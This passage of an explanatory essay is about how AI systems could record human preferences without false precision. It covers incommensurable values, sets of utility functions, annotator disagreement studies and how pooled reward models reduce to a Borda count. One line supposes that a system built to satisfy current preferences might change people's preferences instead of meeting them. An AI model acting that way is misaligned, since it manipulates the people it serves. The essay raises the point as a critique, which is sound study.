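Anthropic looked at five benefits of AI, each paired with a matching harm. One pair was learning with AI and losing the ability to think without it. A lawyer in Israel used AI to save time on contracts and also wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" In all five pairs, people who raised the benefit were more likely than others to raise the harm. The two occurred together 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as the baseline.

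The strongest link was between emotional support and emotional dependence. About 16% of people mentioned the support as a benefit and 12% mentioned dependence as a harm. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would mention both. Since 22% mentioned at least one, the overlap must be about 6%, or three times the chance level. Even so, only about six in every 16 people who valued the support also mentioned dependence as a harm.

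The link was weakest for the economic pair. Even there, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a follow-up analysis of the same interviews, found that people who reported the largest speedups from AI were more worried about losing their jobs to it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the order of the questions could have led people to dwell on tensions, because Claude asked about positive visions first and then about developments that would go against them. The company argues that this effect should be roughly uniform, whereas the co-occurrence ratio varied from 1.6 to 3.0 across the five pairs. But the ratio has a different maximum for each pair, which weakens this argument. Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who worried about illusory productivity also praised the time savings, the ratio could reach only 2. For emotional support,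 the maximum is about 6. Some variation would therefore appear even if the question order affected all five pairs equally. Talkative people, who mention more of everything, could also raise all the ratios.

A better reply is that question order doesn't easily explain what people feared. The question invited them to name obstacles to their vision, but those excited about emotional support worried more about getting it and becoming too dependent on it, which is a conflict within the hope itself.

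Anthropic also rated each transcript's overall sentiment from 1 to 7 and counted 67% of people as positive. A middle score could come from someone with no strong feelings or from someone with great hopes and fears. These people would probably react differently to a new AI product, so the separate lists of hopes and fears are more useful than the score.

### Wanting to want something else

A list of wants doesn't capture the structure of some inner conflicts. One interviewee in South Korea got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and reproached themselves for it. They wanted the answers but, it seems, also wanted not to rely on them.

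The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such cases in 1971. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire. Someone with a second-order volition also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, explains that the willing addict is content to be moved by his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

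All three take the drug, but a reader could tell them apart by what they write. Frankfurt was writing about free will, which he says a person exercises "in securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions" (quoted by Pomona College). But his distinction is also a reason for a system that reads text to store "I always end up driving" and "I wish I didn't want to" as wants at different levels, instead of letting one cancel the other.

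Automatically acting on the higher-level desire would be a mistake, though. People may write that they wish they drove less because they expect the reader to approve. Second-order desires can also conflict, as when someone wants to be more ambitious and also wants to be content with less, and going up another level may only repeat the problem.

### Wants without a common scale

Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows which of his conflicting desires he wants to act on. In other cases, a person endorses both desires and can't rank the options that would satisfy them. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better but they don't seem equally good either.

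The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) separates two claims about such cases. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and options are incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. The ancient Greeks, who had no irrational numbers, could see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side but couldn't express exactly how much longer. Similarly, a person may judge that one job is better than another without being able to give the difference as a number. The 55% and 45% in the earlier example make sense only if work and family share a unit.

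The best-known argument that some options defy the usual ranking is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with careers in law and philosophy:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.

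So the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the philosophical one, including the legal career with an extra $1,000. The legal career is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the philosophical one.

The second premise is hard to deny if money matters at all and nothing else has changed. The first and third are matters of judgment. Chang asks the reader to fill in the details until neither career seems better, and someone who reaches that point after long thought would rarely find that $1,000 settles the choice. If the premises are right, no single utility function can represent the person's view, just as in the earlier choice between emigrating and staying.

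Many philosophers conclude that the careers are incomparable. Chang disagrees and proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, and ends with a very bad one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny change along the series could determine whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

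### Ignorance or vagueness?

A sceptic can reply that one career is better and we just don't know which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. A person tastes coffee and tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is unclear what fact she could be missing. The sceptic can accept this and still say that we are ignorant about careers, where nobody has such authority. Chang replies that a hiring committee that has studied two candidates' work in depth may have positive evidence that neither shows more talent, not just a lack of evidence either way.

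When a system reads people's letters, an apparent conflict between one person's wants will often come from a lack of information. A resident who can't choose between two street plans may not know how loud electric vans are, and a demonstration might be enough for her to choose.

Vagueness is a stronger rival explanation. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson describes Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Canada and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Adding 5 kronor to the price of the Canadian trip makes it slightly worse, but doesn't make it worse than Florida if it wasn't already. Elson suggests that the exchange rate between price and excitement is vague, just as it is vague how many lost hairs would offset a given thickening of the rest. If so, it is indeterminate which holiday is better, and no fourth relation is needed. Since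 we already have vague words, Elson thinks the burden of proof lies with those who propose something more exotic.

John Broome argued more ambitiously that vagueness rules out cases where "better", "worse" and "equal" are all definitely false. His argument depends on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Elson rejects this principle, citing cases such as two philosophers who match in every respect that clearly matters, but one of whom is the better speaker. The weaker speaker is definitely not the better philosopher, but it may be indeterminate whether the stronger speaker is better or the two are equal. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also disputes Broome's conclusion, using a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

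Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that we can settle a vague question with an arbitrary decision. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But someone who arbitrarily declares investment banking a better career than interior design still faces the question of which is better. This seems right for careers, but it has less force for Katie's holiday, where picking a rough exchange rate between money and polar bears might well be all there is to do.

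On every view except the sceptic's, it would be wrong to record a winner or an exact tie, but the dispute still affects what a system should do next. If the resident lacks information, the system can supply it. If her standard is vague, the system can pick any reasonable cut-off, provided it records the cut-off as a stipulation. But if the options are on a par, the choice is hers, and the system would be making it for her by picking a cut-off.

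### A set of utility functions

A record can hold such cases if it represents one person with several utility functions instead of one. Call the set U. The rule is:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) for every u in U

When the functions disagree, the record contains no preference between the two options.

The resident wants both quiet and easy deliveries. Each plan is scored from 0 to 10 on both, and w is the weight she puts on quiet, so a plan's utility is u = w × quiet + (1 − w) × deliveries. Her letter shows that both matter to her, but not exactly how much of one she would trade for the other, so the set contains every w from 0.3 to 0.7. Each plan's utility changes linearly with w, so a plan that has the highest utility at both 0.3 and 0.7 also has the highest utility at every weight in between.

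| Plan | Quiet | Deliveries | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open street | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Full closure | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Full closure with a parcel locker | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Closure with morning deliveries | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

The open street scores higher at w = 0.3 and full closure scores higher at w = 0.7, so she has no preference between them. The parcel locker makes closure better at every weight, but closure with the locker still doesn't beat the open street at w = 0.3. The set of functions therefore reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement argument without contradiction. Averaging the functions would lose this pattern, because at w = 0.5 the open street and full closure both score 5.5, and adding the locker raises closure to 6, above the open street.

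The set is still enough to make a decision here, because closure with morning deliveries beats every other plan at every weight. The council can recommend it to her without determining how much she values quiet relative to deliveries.

The range of weights resembles the paperclip robot's range of values for θ, but the robot put probabilities on θ because θ had one true value, which the person could reveal. The resident may have no true w to reveal. If a system still put even odds on 0.3 and 0.7 and took the average, it would get 0.5, which produces the false tie again.

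Leaving gaps in her preferences can make her worse off. Suppose the council offers her closure with the locker and she swaps it for the open street, which is permissible because neither is preferred. She then swaps the open street for plain closure, which is also permissible, and ends up with something worse than she started with at every weight. Some decision theorists argue from such sequences that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley's reply that a person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. A system acting for her would need a record of her past options to follow that rule. Chang is less concerned and thinks that hard choices rationally permit people to change direction at some loss.

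It is also hard to decide how wide the set should be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes the standard technical response to values without a common measure, which is to keep every option that no other option beats on all counts. In the table, that would rule out only plain closure, because the locker improves on it and takes nothing away. The narrower range of weights recommends a single plan, but only by assuming that she would trade quiet for deliveries within certain limits. The paper objects, following Isaiah Berlin, that some values have no correct weights. A range is easier to defend than one number, since a resident can often tell that a trade would be absurd without knowing which trade would be exactly fair. But the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are still more precise than anything in her letter. *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that a different representation, which gives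 each option an interval of values, has a related problem because it cannot capture options that are on a par.

Ordinary preference data seldom contain gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers generally make people pick one of two options, which can make a fully rational person look erratic. If the resident has to choose between the open street and full closure, she may pick each about half the time. The Bradley–Terry model would then give them equal scores, producing the same false tie as before. Letting her answer "I can't rank these" would preserve the gap.

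A language model may also fill in a preference that a person has left open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested leading models on problems where the stated preferences either did or did not determine an answer. The models systematically failed to distinguish the two kinds of problem, even when they only had to check a proposed answer. Computing the comparison from stored scores, as in the table, is therefore safer than asking a model which plan the resident prefers.

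### Are preferences the right material?

A set of utility functions still represents preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic in any form, because people construct them from reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that context (commensuration), and finally decides. The resident can easily rank the plans by quiet and by deliveries separately, but she has trouble weighing the two against each other. A record of only her final choice would not show that difficulty.

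Critics of using preferences as the standard for alignment also object that preferences change and that circumstances can shape them, so that someone with few options may learn to want little. It may also be easier for a system designed to satisfy current preferences to change them than to meet them. And a preference can be prejudiced or uninformed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes the middle position that preferences are evidence relevant to alignment but not its final standard.

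There are several reasons to keep using preferences and utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a complete list of comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. They also accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Preferences are also easier to test, since we can check whether a person makes the predicted choice. Values are not obviously easier to learn than preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that neither is necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

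Recording stated preferences also protects people from overconfident interpreters. A system that infers that a resident "really" values community could use this to override her plain request for a parking space. If the record contains both her request and the inferred value, she or someone else can object.

Learning from people's reasons instead of their preferences doesn't prevent collapse either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns principles from the reasons people give for their choices. One of its prompts has a language model combine several justifications into a single principle without highlighting their contextual details. If one resident wants quiet because she works nights and another because he puts his children to bed at seven, such a prompt could turn both reasons into "the street should be quiet". The council would then not know that she needs quiet at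 noon and he needs it in the evening.

It probably works best to store each preference with the reason for it and the conditions under which the person would give it up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further by proposing to align an AI assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. Such a standard could require the assistant to point out a hard choice and leave it to the user. But they also want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate these standards, and those people will disagree.

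## Does a disagreement reflect different values, noise or an unclear question?

Two residents who give a council opposite answers may want different things, they may have understood the question differently, or one of them may have ticked the wrong box. Averaging the answers cancels out accidental errors, but it also hides minority views.

### Writers who disagree and readers who disagree

Two clerks read the letter from the resident who wrote, "Close it if you must, but my mother's carer comes by car." One files it under support for closure and the other under opposition. The resulting disagreement in the council's data is between the clerks, about what one resident meant, and the council can settle it by phoning her. If her neighbour writes that no car should enter for any reason, the two residents do want different things, and the clerks may agree completely about that.

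Readers often disagree about which values lie behind a text. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party political system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because several parties solve problems better than one. The person who made the argument may have had any of these values in mind, or none.

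In one dataset, annotators labelled 9,324 arguments using a list of 54 values. For eight of the most common values, the researchers compared the labels of the four annotators whose work overlapped most. The four disagreed about achievement on 36 arguments for every 100 on which they agreed, compared with 11 for dependability. All the annotators came from Western backgrounds, so a wider pool might disagree more.

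Homayounirad and colleagues then tried to predict which arguments readers would dispute. Some of their models predicted each annotator's label and checked whether the predictions differed, while others were trained directly on past disputes. They compared the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the disputed arguments with few false alarms. The best direct model scored 0.80, and the best model that predicted individual labels scored 0.36. The real gap is probably smaller, because the test data for some methods probably contained extra disputes. Random guessing scored 0.51, but it should score below 0.3 if disputes were as rare as in the original data. Still, a council could use a direct model to choose which letters a second clerk should read.

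Agreement between readers doesn't prove they are right. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that human readers and language models inferred from texts with the emotions the writers reported, and found that both were often wrong. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Telling a model about the writer's demographics helped only slightly.

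A reader may also disagree with their own earlier reading. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the whole task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert mostly cut the texts in the same places but changed many of the labels. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

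Language models scored between 0.50 and 0.85 on the same labels, though they repeated the task almost immediately. Results from one reader of ancient myths are weak evidence about council clerks. A model that always gives a letter the same label may be misreading it the same way each time.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements between annotators who compared pairs of chatbot responses in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair). Not counting pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

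The researchers read 100 of these disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
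| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

When a request is underspecified, annotators can disagree because the question is unclear. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response the chatbot described itself as a robust server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both fit the request, so the annotators' choice depended on what they thought the user wanted.

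The "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's responses that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. They contribute to only a minority of the disputes, which is a problem for the common practice of treating dissenting labels as noise. The most common cause is that some people like longer answers than others do, so the table doesn't show deep moral division either.

Each column adds up to about 160% because a dispute can have several causes. The shares are also rough. When three of the researchers independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed (their kappa scores were 0.59 and 0.58).

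They also judged the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) instead asked annotators for their reasons in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The causes in the annotators' explanations only weakly matched those that linguists had identified earlier, at 0.30 on a scale similar to kappa. A council that wants to know why residents disagree should therefore ask them for reasons instead of guessing afterwards.

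### Should a dataset keep every label?

Datasets have usually kept only the label that most annotators chose. Suppose a fifth of all readers consistently understand a phrase differently from the rest, and five readers chosen at random label each letter containing it. The minority reading will get a majority of votes on only about 6% of the letters, and the dataset will not record it for the other 94%.

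In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argued that researchers shouldn't discard differences between annotators' labels, and proposed the term "human label variation". Two readings can both be plausible, whereas "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. Researchers who keep the individual labels can still compute a majority later.

Keeping individual labels isn't enough if the model trained on them can't represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label. Both kinds gave each response a single score, and neither did better than chance at telling which pairs of responses annotators had disagreed about. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response did somewhat better.

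The main objection to keeping every label is that some labels are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured how many. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, without being told who had written it. The study counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reason for it.

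By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained at least one error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so many items still had more than one label that somebody stood by.

In one item, a text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide how this related to the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called it a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not $5. The annotator later rejected that reason, since a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two others still found it sensible. A majority vote on the reason among the four annotators would have ended in a tie.

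The 37.6% probably overstates how common errors are elsewhere, because the researchers chose items that already had different labels. The annotators also read everybody's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed an error. This difference is important when the text expresses what people want, because a resident who supports closure until she reads her neighbour's letter hasn't made a mistake in her first letter.

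*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a compromise between keeping every label and keeping only the majority label. Its statistical model assumes that each group of annotators has one true label for each item, and that individual annotators sometimes answer arbitrarily. It estimates the groups' labels and each person's reliability together, so it can remove arbitrary answers while keeping consistent differences between groups.

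On simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels even when the groups often disagreed. Methods that assume one true label recovered fewer of them as disagreement increased. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method without groups. MACE treats a minority member's honest answers as errors, so it underestimates how reliable careful minority annotators are.

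NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input, though, and it treats annotators who disagree with their own group as careless. It also overestimates disagreement when the groups rarely differ.

### Three explanations for a 50–50 split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what a set of answers can reveal when nothing is known about groups. Suppose a council asks residents to choose between closing a street and leaving it open. Count "close" as +1, "leave open" as −1, and any other response, such as a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare, as 0. A person may answer differently on different days, so each person has an average answer, m, between −1 and +1, and a probability, a, of giving a 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

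- **Average direction, μ,** is the average of m across people. It is positive if the street leans towards closure.
- **Persistent disagreement, τ,** is the variance of m, or the average squared distance between each person's m and μ. It measures stable differences between people and ignores each person's own wavering.
- **Non-binary share, α,** is the average of a, the share of responses that favour neither option.

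Now suppose the council's form is anonymous and offers only the two options. Saravanan and colleagues assume that anyone who favours neither option picks one as if tossing a fair coin. The share choosing closure is then (1 + μ)/2. A 50–50 result shows that μ = 0, but at least three very different distributions of opinion on the street could produce it.

| What the street is like | τ | α | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | If "neither" is allowed |
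|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody wavers | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | Gives the same answer half the time | Nobody chooses it |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | Always gives the same answer | Nobody chooses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | Gives the same answer half the time | Everybody chooses it |

If everybody on a street wavers, each person's m is 0, so there is no variance between people. If the street is split into two firm camps, half the people have an m of +1 and half have an m of −1. Each person is then 1 away from the average of 0, so τ = 1.

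The same problem affects results that look decisive. The paper proves that forced choices are compatible with every combination that satisfies:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% choose closure, μ is 0.4 and α can be as high as 0.6. At that maximum, 40% of residents want closure, 60% have no preference and nobody is opposed. Half of the 60% happen to tick "close", which brings the total to 70%. But the same result could come from a street where 70% firmly want closure and 30% firmly oppose it. The council would need to compensate people only on the second street, and it can't tell from its form which street it has.

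Collecting more forms doesn't help, because both streets produce exactly the same distribution of answers. Any procedure that tries to tell two such streets apart from anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

The last two columns of the table show the remedy. Asking the same people twice identifies τ, because only stable differences between people make someone more likely to repeat their own answer than to match another person's. Letting people answer "neither" identifies α directly. Each method leaves the other quantity uncertain, so the council needs both.

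The calculation for τ is short. Two answers that match, both +1 or both −1, have a product of +1, and two that differ have a product of −1. The probability that they differ is therefore (1 − average product)/2. For two different people, the average product is μ². For the same person asked twice, it is the average of m², which by the definition of variance is μ² + τ. This gives:

- disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²)/2
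- disagreement of a person with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2
- difference between the two = τ/2

Suppose two randomly chosen residents disagree with probability 0.5, and one resident asked twice gives different answers with probability 0.1. The difference is 0.4, so τ = 0.8, and most of the disagreement is persistent. These figures could come from two equal camps whose members choose their own side about 95% of the time, or from a street where 80% of people are firmly and evenly divided and 20% answer at random. Those 20% may be wavering or may have no preference, and the council would need the "neither" option to find out which.

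If 100 residents answered twice and the true τ were 0.8, the estimate would usually be within about 0.12 of it. That is accurate enough to tell whether the street's residents disagree with each other or are changing their own answers.

Few studies ask people the same question twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten participants compared the same chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If every change was a complete reversal, participants disagreed with their own slight preferences 41.4% of the time. Two people can't disagree more than half the time on average, so τ for these preferences could be no higher than about 0.17. But some participants may only have moved to "about the same", and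 ten people are too few for a firm estimate.

The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This makes the test more reliable, but in the street example the same rule would exclude the 88 residents who mildly preferred full closure.

The identity also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable views. Memory can break this assumption. Suppose everybody wavers, so the true τ is 0, but a quarter of people remember their first answer and repeat it. Self-disagreement falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the formula gives a τ of 0.25. A longer gap between the answers reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds, which makes the estimate of τ too low.

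### What to do about each kind of disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule. If α is above a chosen threshold, the system should ask a better question or let people abstain. If α is low but τ is high, it should keep the difference and serve people differently where possible. If both are low, it should average out the noise.

Averaging is useful when people share a leaning but waver in their answers. Suppose every resident would favor closure on 70% of the days they were asked. The council would learn little from one answer, but could estimate the leaning from a hundred. If residents are instead split into two camps with firm views, the average describes neither camp, so the council should keep both positions on record.

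The rule checks α first because it is risky to average or personalise answers that people gave only because the form forced them to choose. The designer sets the two thresholds, which were both 0.15 in the simulations.

All of the paper's tests use synthetic data built to match its assumptions. The researchers simulated cases that called for each of the three actions but produced the same forced choices. A system that saw only those choices did little better than guessing. Repeating questions revealed persistent differences, and allowing "neither" as an answer revealed missing preferences. The system needed both to choose the right action reliably. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how real people answer repeated questions.

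A high τ also doesn't prove that people have different values. Suppose two residents both want a street closed except to disabled drivers. One takes "closed" to mean no cars and always votes against the closure, while the other assumes that exemptions are included and always votes for it. Their answers never change, so the formula treats an unclear question as persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ can reflect people interpreting a task differently. To rule this out, a council has to ask residents how they understood the question, or reword it and see whether the disagreement disappears.

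A single "neither" button groups residents who think the options are equally good with residents who can't compare them, including anyone for whom the options are on a par in Chang's sense. Separate buttons would distinguish them. Offering "neither" both times would also show whether the same people choose it again, which would suggest a settled lack of preference rather than momentary indecision.

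Assuming a fair coin makes forced choices look better than they may be, since undecided people may lean towards whatever exists already. If 40% want closure, 40% oppose it and the undecided 20% all tick "leave open", the form shows a 60–40 majority against closure on an evenly divided street, so even μ is wrong.

### From forced choices to letters

A letter can express some of the answers that a fixed set of options leaves out. A resident can write "I don't mind either way" even if nobody offered her "neither" as an option. She can also explain what she thinks closure involves and give her reason. In the NLI study that collected annotators' reasons, about 13% of the data included cases where people chose the same label but understood the text differently, which would have looked like agreement from the labels alone.

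*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels at once. They chose just one in 83% of responses, which the researchers take as a sign that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than each person's uncertainty. Asking the same people again would give stronger evidence, because someone can give one clear answer today and a different one next week.

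But letters also violate two of the theorem's conditions. People without a preference seldom write to the council, so the share of letters that express no preference will usually be well below the true α. Somebody also has to read the letters, which introduces the disagreement between readers.

We can use the same identity to measure that disagreement. Suppose the council has a large pool of clerks who sort letters into support and opposition. Two clerks give the same letter different labels 30% of the time, and a clerk who rereads a letter a month later changes the label 10% of the time. The difference is 0.2, so τ is 0.4, and the clerks consistently differ in how they read. Having the same clerks read the letters more times would not remove these differences. The council would have to ask the writers, or at least agree on what the labels mean.

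To measure how stable the residents' own views are, the council would need a second letter from each of them, not just a second reading of the first. If a resident's two letters receive different labels, she may have changed her mind or the clerk may have read her differently, so it is safest to have several clerks read both. With a hundred residents, two letters each and three readings per letter, that makes 600 readings, which a language model could do much faster than clerks. The council would then need to check the model's readings against what the residents say they meant.

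### Learning from the values behind a label

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) presents MC-STL, a method that groups labels by the values that seem to lie behind them. It can do this by clustering similar reasons that labellers wrote, applying an established list of values, or using labellers' backgrounds as a stand-in for their values. For one set of labels about duties, the clustering produced three groups: one centred on care and compassion, one on law and protection from harm, and one on dignity and autonomy.

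The model represents each text as a list of numbers and learns another list for each value group. To predict a label, it adds the group's numbers to the text's, so the same text can receive different predictions for different groups. Training also pushes the predictions for each group to match how often that group chose each label. Otherwise, the model could be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one group and underconfident for another.

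Parappan and Henao compared MC-STL with a similar model that ignored values and with one trained only on majority labels. They used four sources of data:

- ValuePrism has about 218,000 judgments, with reasons, on 31,000 everyday situations.
- HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with the one that a person preferred.
- DICES-990 has 990 chatbot conversations, and 60 people rated the safety of each.
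- D3CODE has about 4,500 social media posts that 4,309 people from eight regions rated for offensiveness.

| Data | Basis for the groups | MC-STL | Values ignored | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | Written reasons | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| ValuePrism, rights | Written reasons | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ValuePrism, mapped to ten universal values | List of values | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
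| HH-RLHF | List of values | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| DICES-990 | Raters' backgrounds | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| D3CODE | Raters' backgrounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

For HH-RLHF, the score is the share of preferences the model predicted correctly. The other scores are AUCs, which measure how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. MC-STL scored highest on every dataset, beating the model that ignored values by 0.02 to 0.08. On DICES-990, it also came closer to the labels that only a minority of raters had chosen, scoring 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for the model that ignored values and 0.22 for the model trained on majority labels.

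The exception was D3CODE, where MC-STL predicted minority labels less well than the model that ignored values (0.26 against 0.31). The dataset recorded only its raters' gender, age and region, and Parappan and Henao suggest that groups based on so little information still combined people who judged the posts differently. Grouping people by background can thus hide disagreement within each group, the way a majority label does for all raters.

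The comparison also favours MC-STL because it receives each label's value group before predicting the label. In the tests based on written reasons, that group comes from the reason the person gave for the same label. The other models see neither the group nor the reason, so some of MC-STL's gain may come from hints in the reason about which label the person chose. A council would have the same advantage with a resident who explains her view. If she writes only "close it", the system has to guess her values first, and two clerks might well guess differently.

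## What is lost when one score is fitted to everyone?

Most reward models receive neither a person's values nor their reasons. Developers pool the comparisons from all their annotators and fit a single Bradley–Terry score to each response, so nothing in the data separates one person's choices from another's. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but that the model doesn't receive. Hidden context includes the person's identity, the instructions they were following and their mood.

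One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps US students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training on the answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but students who need the grant may not find out how they could afford college.

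### Why the score is a Borda count

The Borda count, a well-known voting rule, ranks options by the average rate at which they beat the others:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over every other option b

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to pooled comparisons puts the options in this order. The theorem holds for a finite set of options, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model that can give each option any score. It holds even if people disagree with each other and none of them follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

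The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its real win rates in the data. Otherwise, the fit could be improved by raising the score of an option that wins more often than predicted or lowering the score of one that wins less often.

If a has a higher Borda count than b, the fit must also give a the higher score. Otherwise, a's predicted chance of beating any third option would be no better than b's, and its predicted chance of beating b would be at most 50%, so a's predicted total couldn't be higher than b's. But the predicted totals equal the real ones, and a's real total is higher. Adding the usual penalty on large scores doesn't change the result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains a separate proof.

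Real reward models are neural networks that see a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, so the theorem describes an ideal case. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which everybody agreed about most options, but half the people loved the rest and half found them worthless. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility on the disputed options.

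### The street under one score

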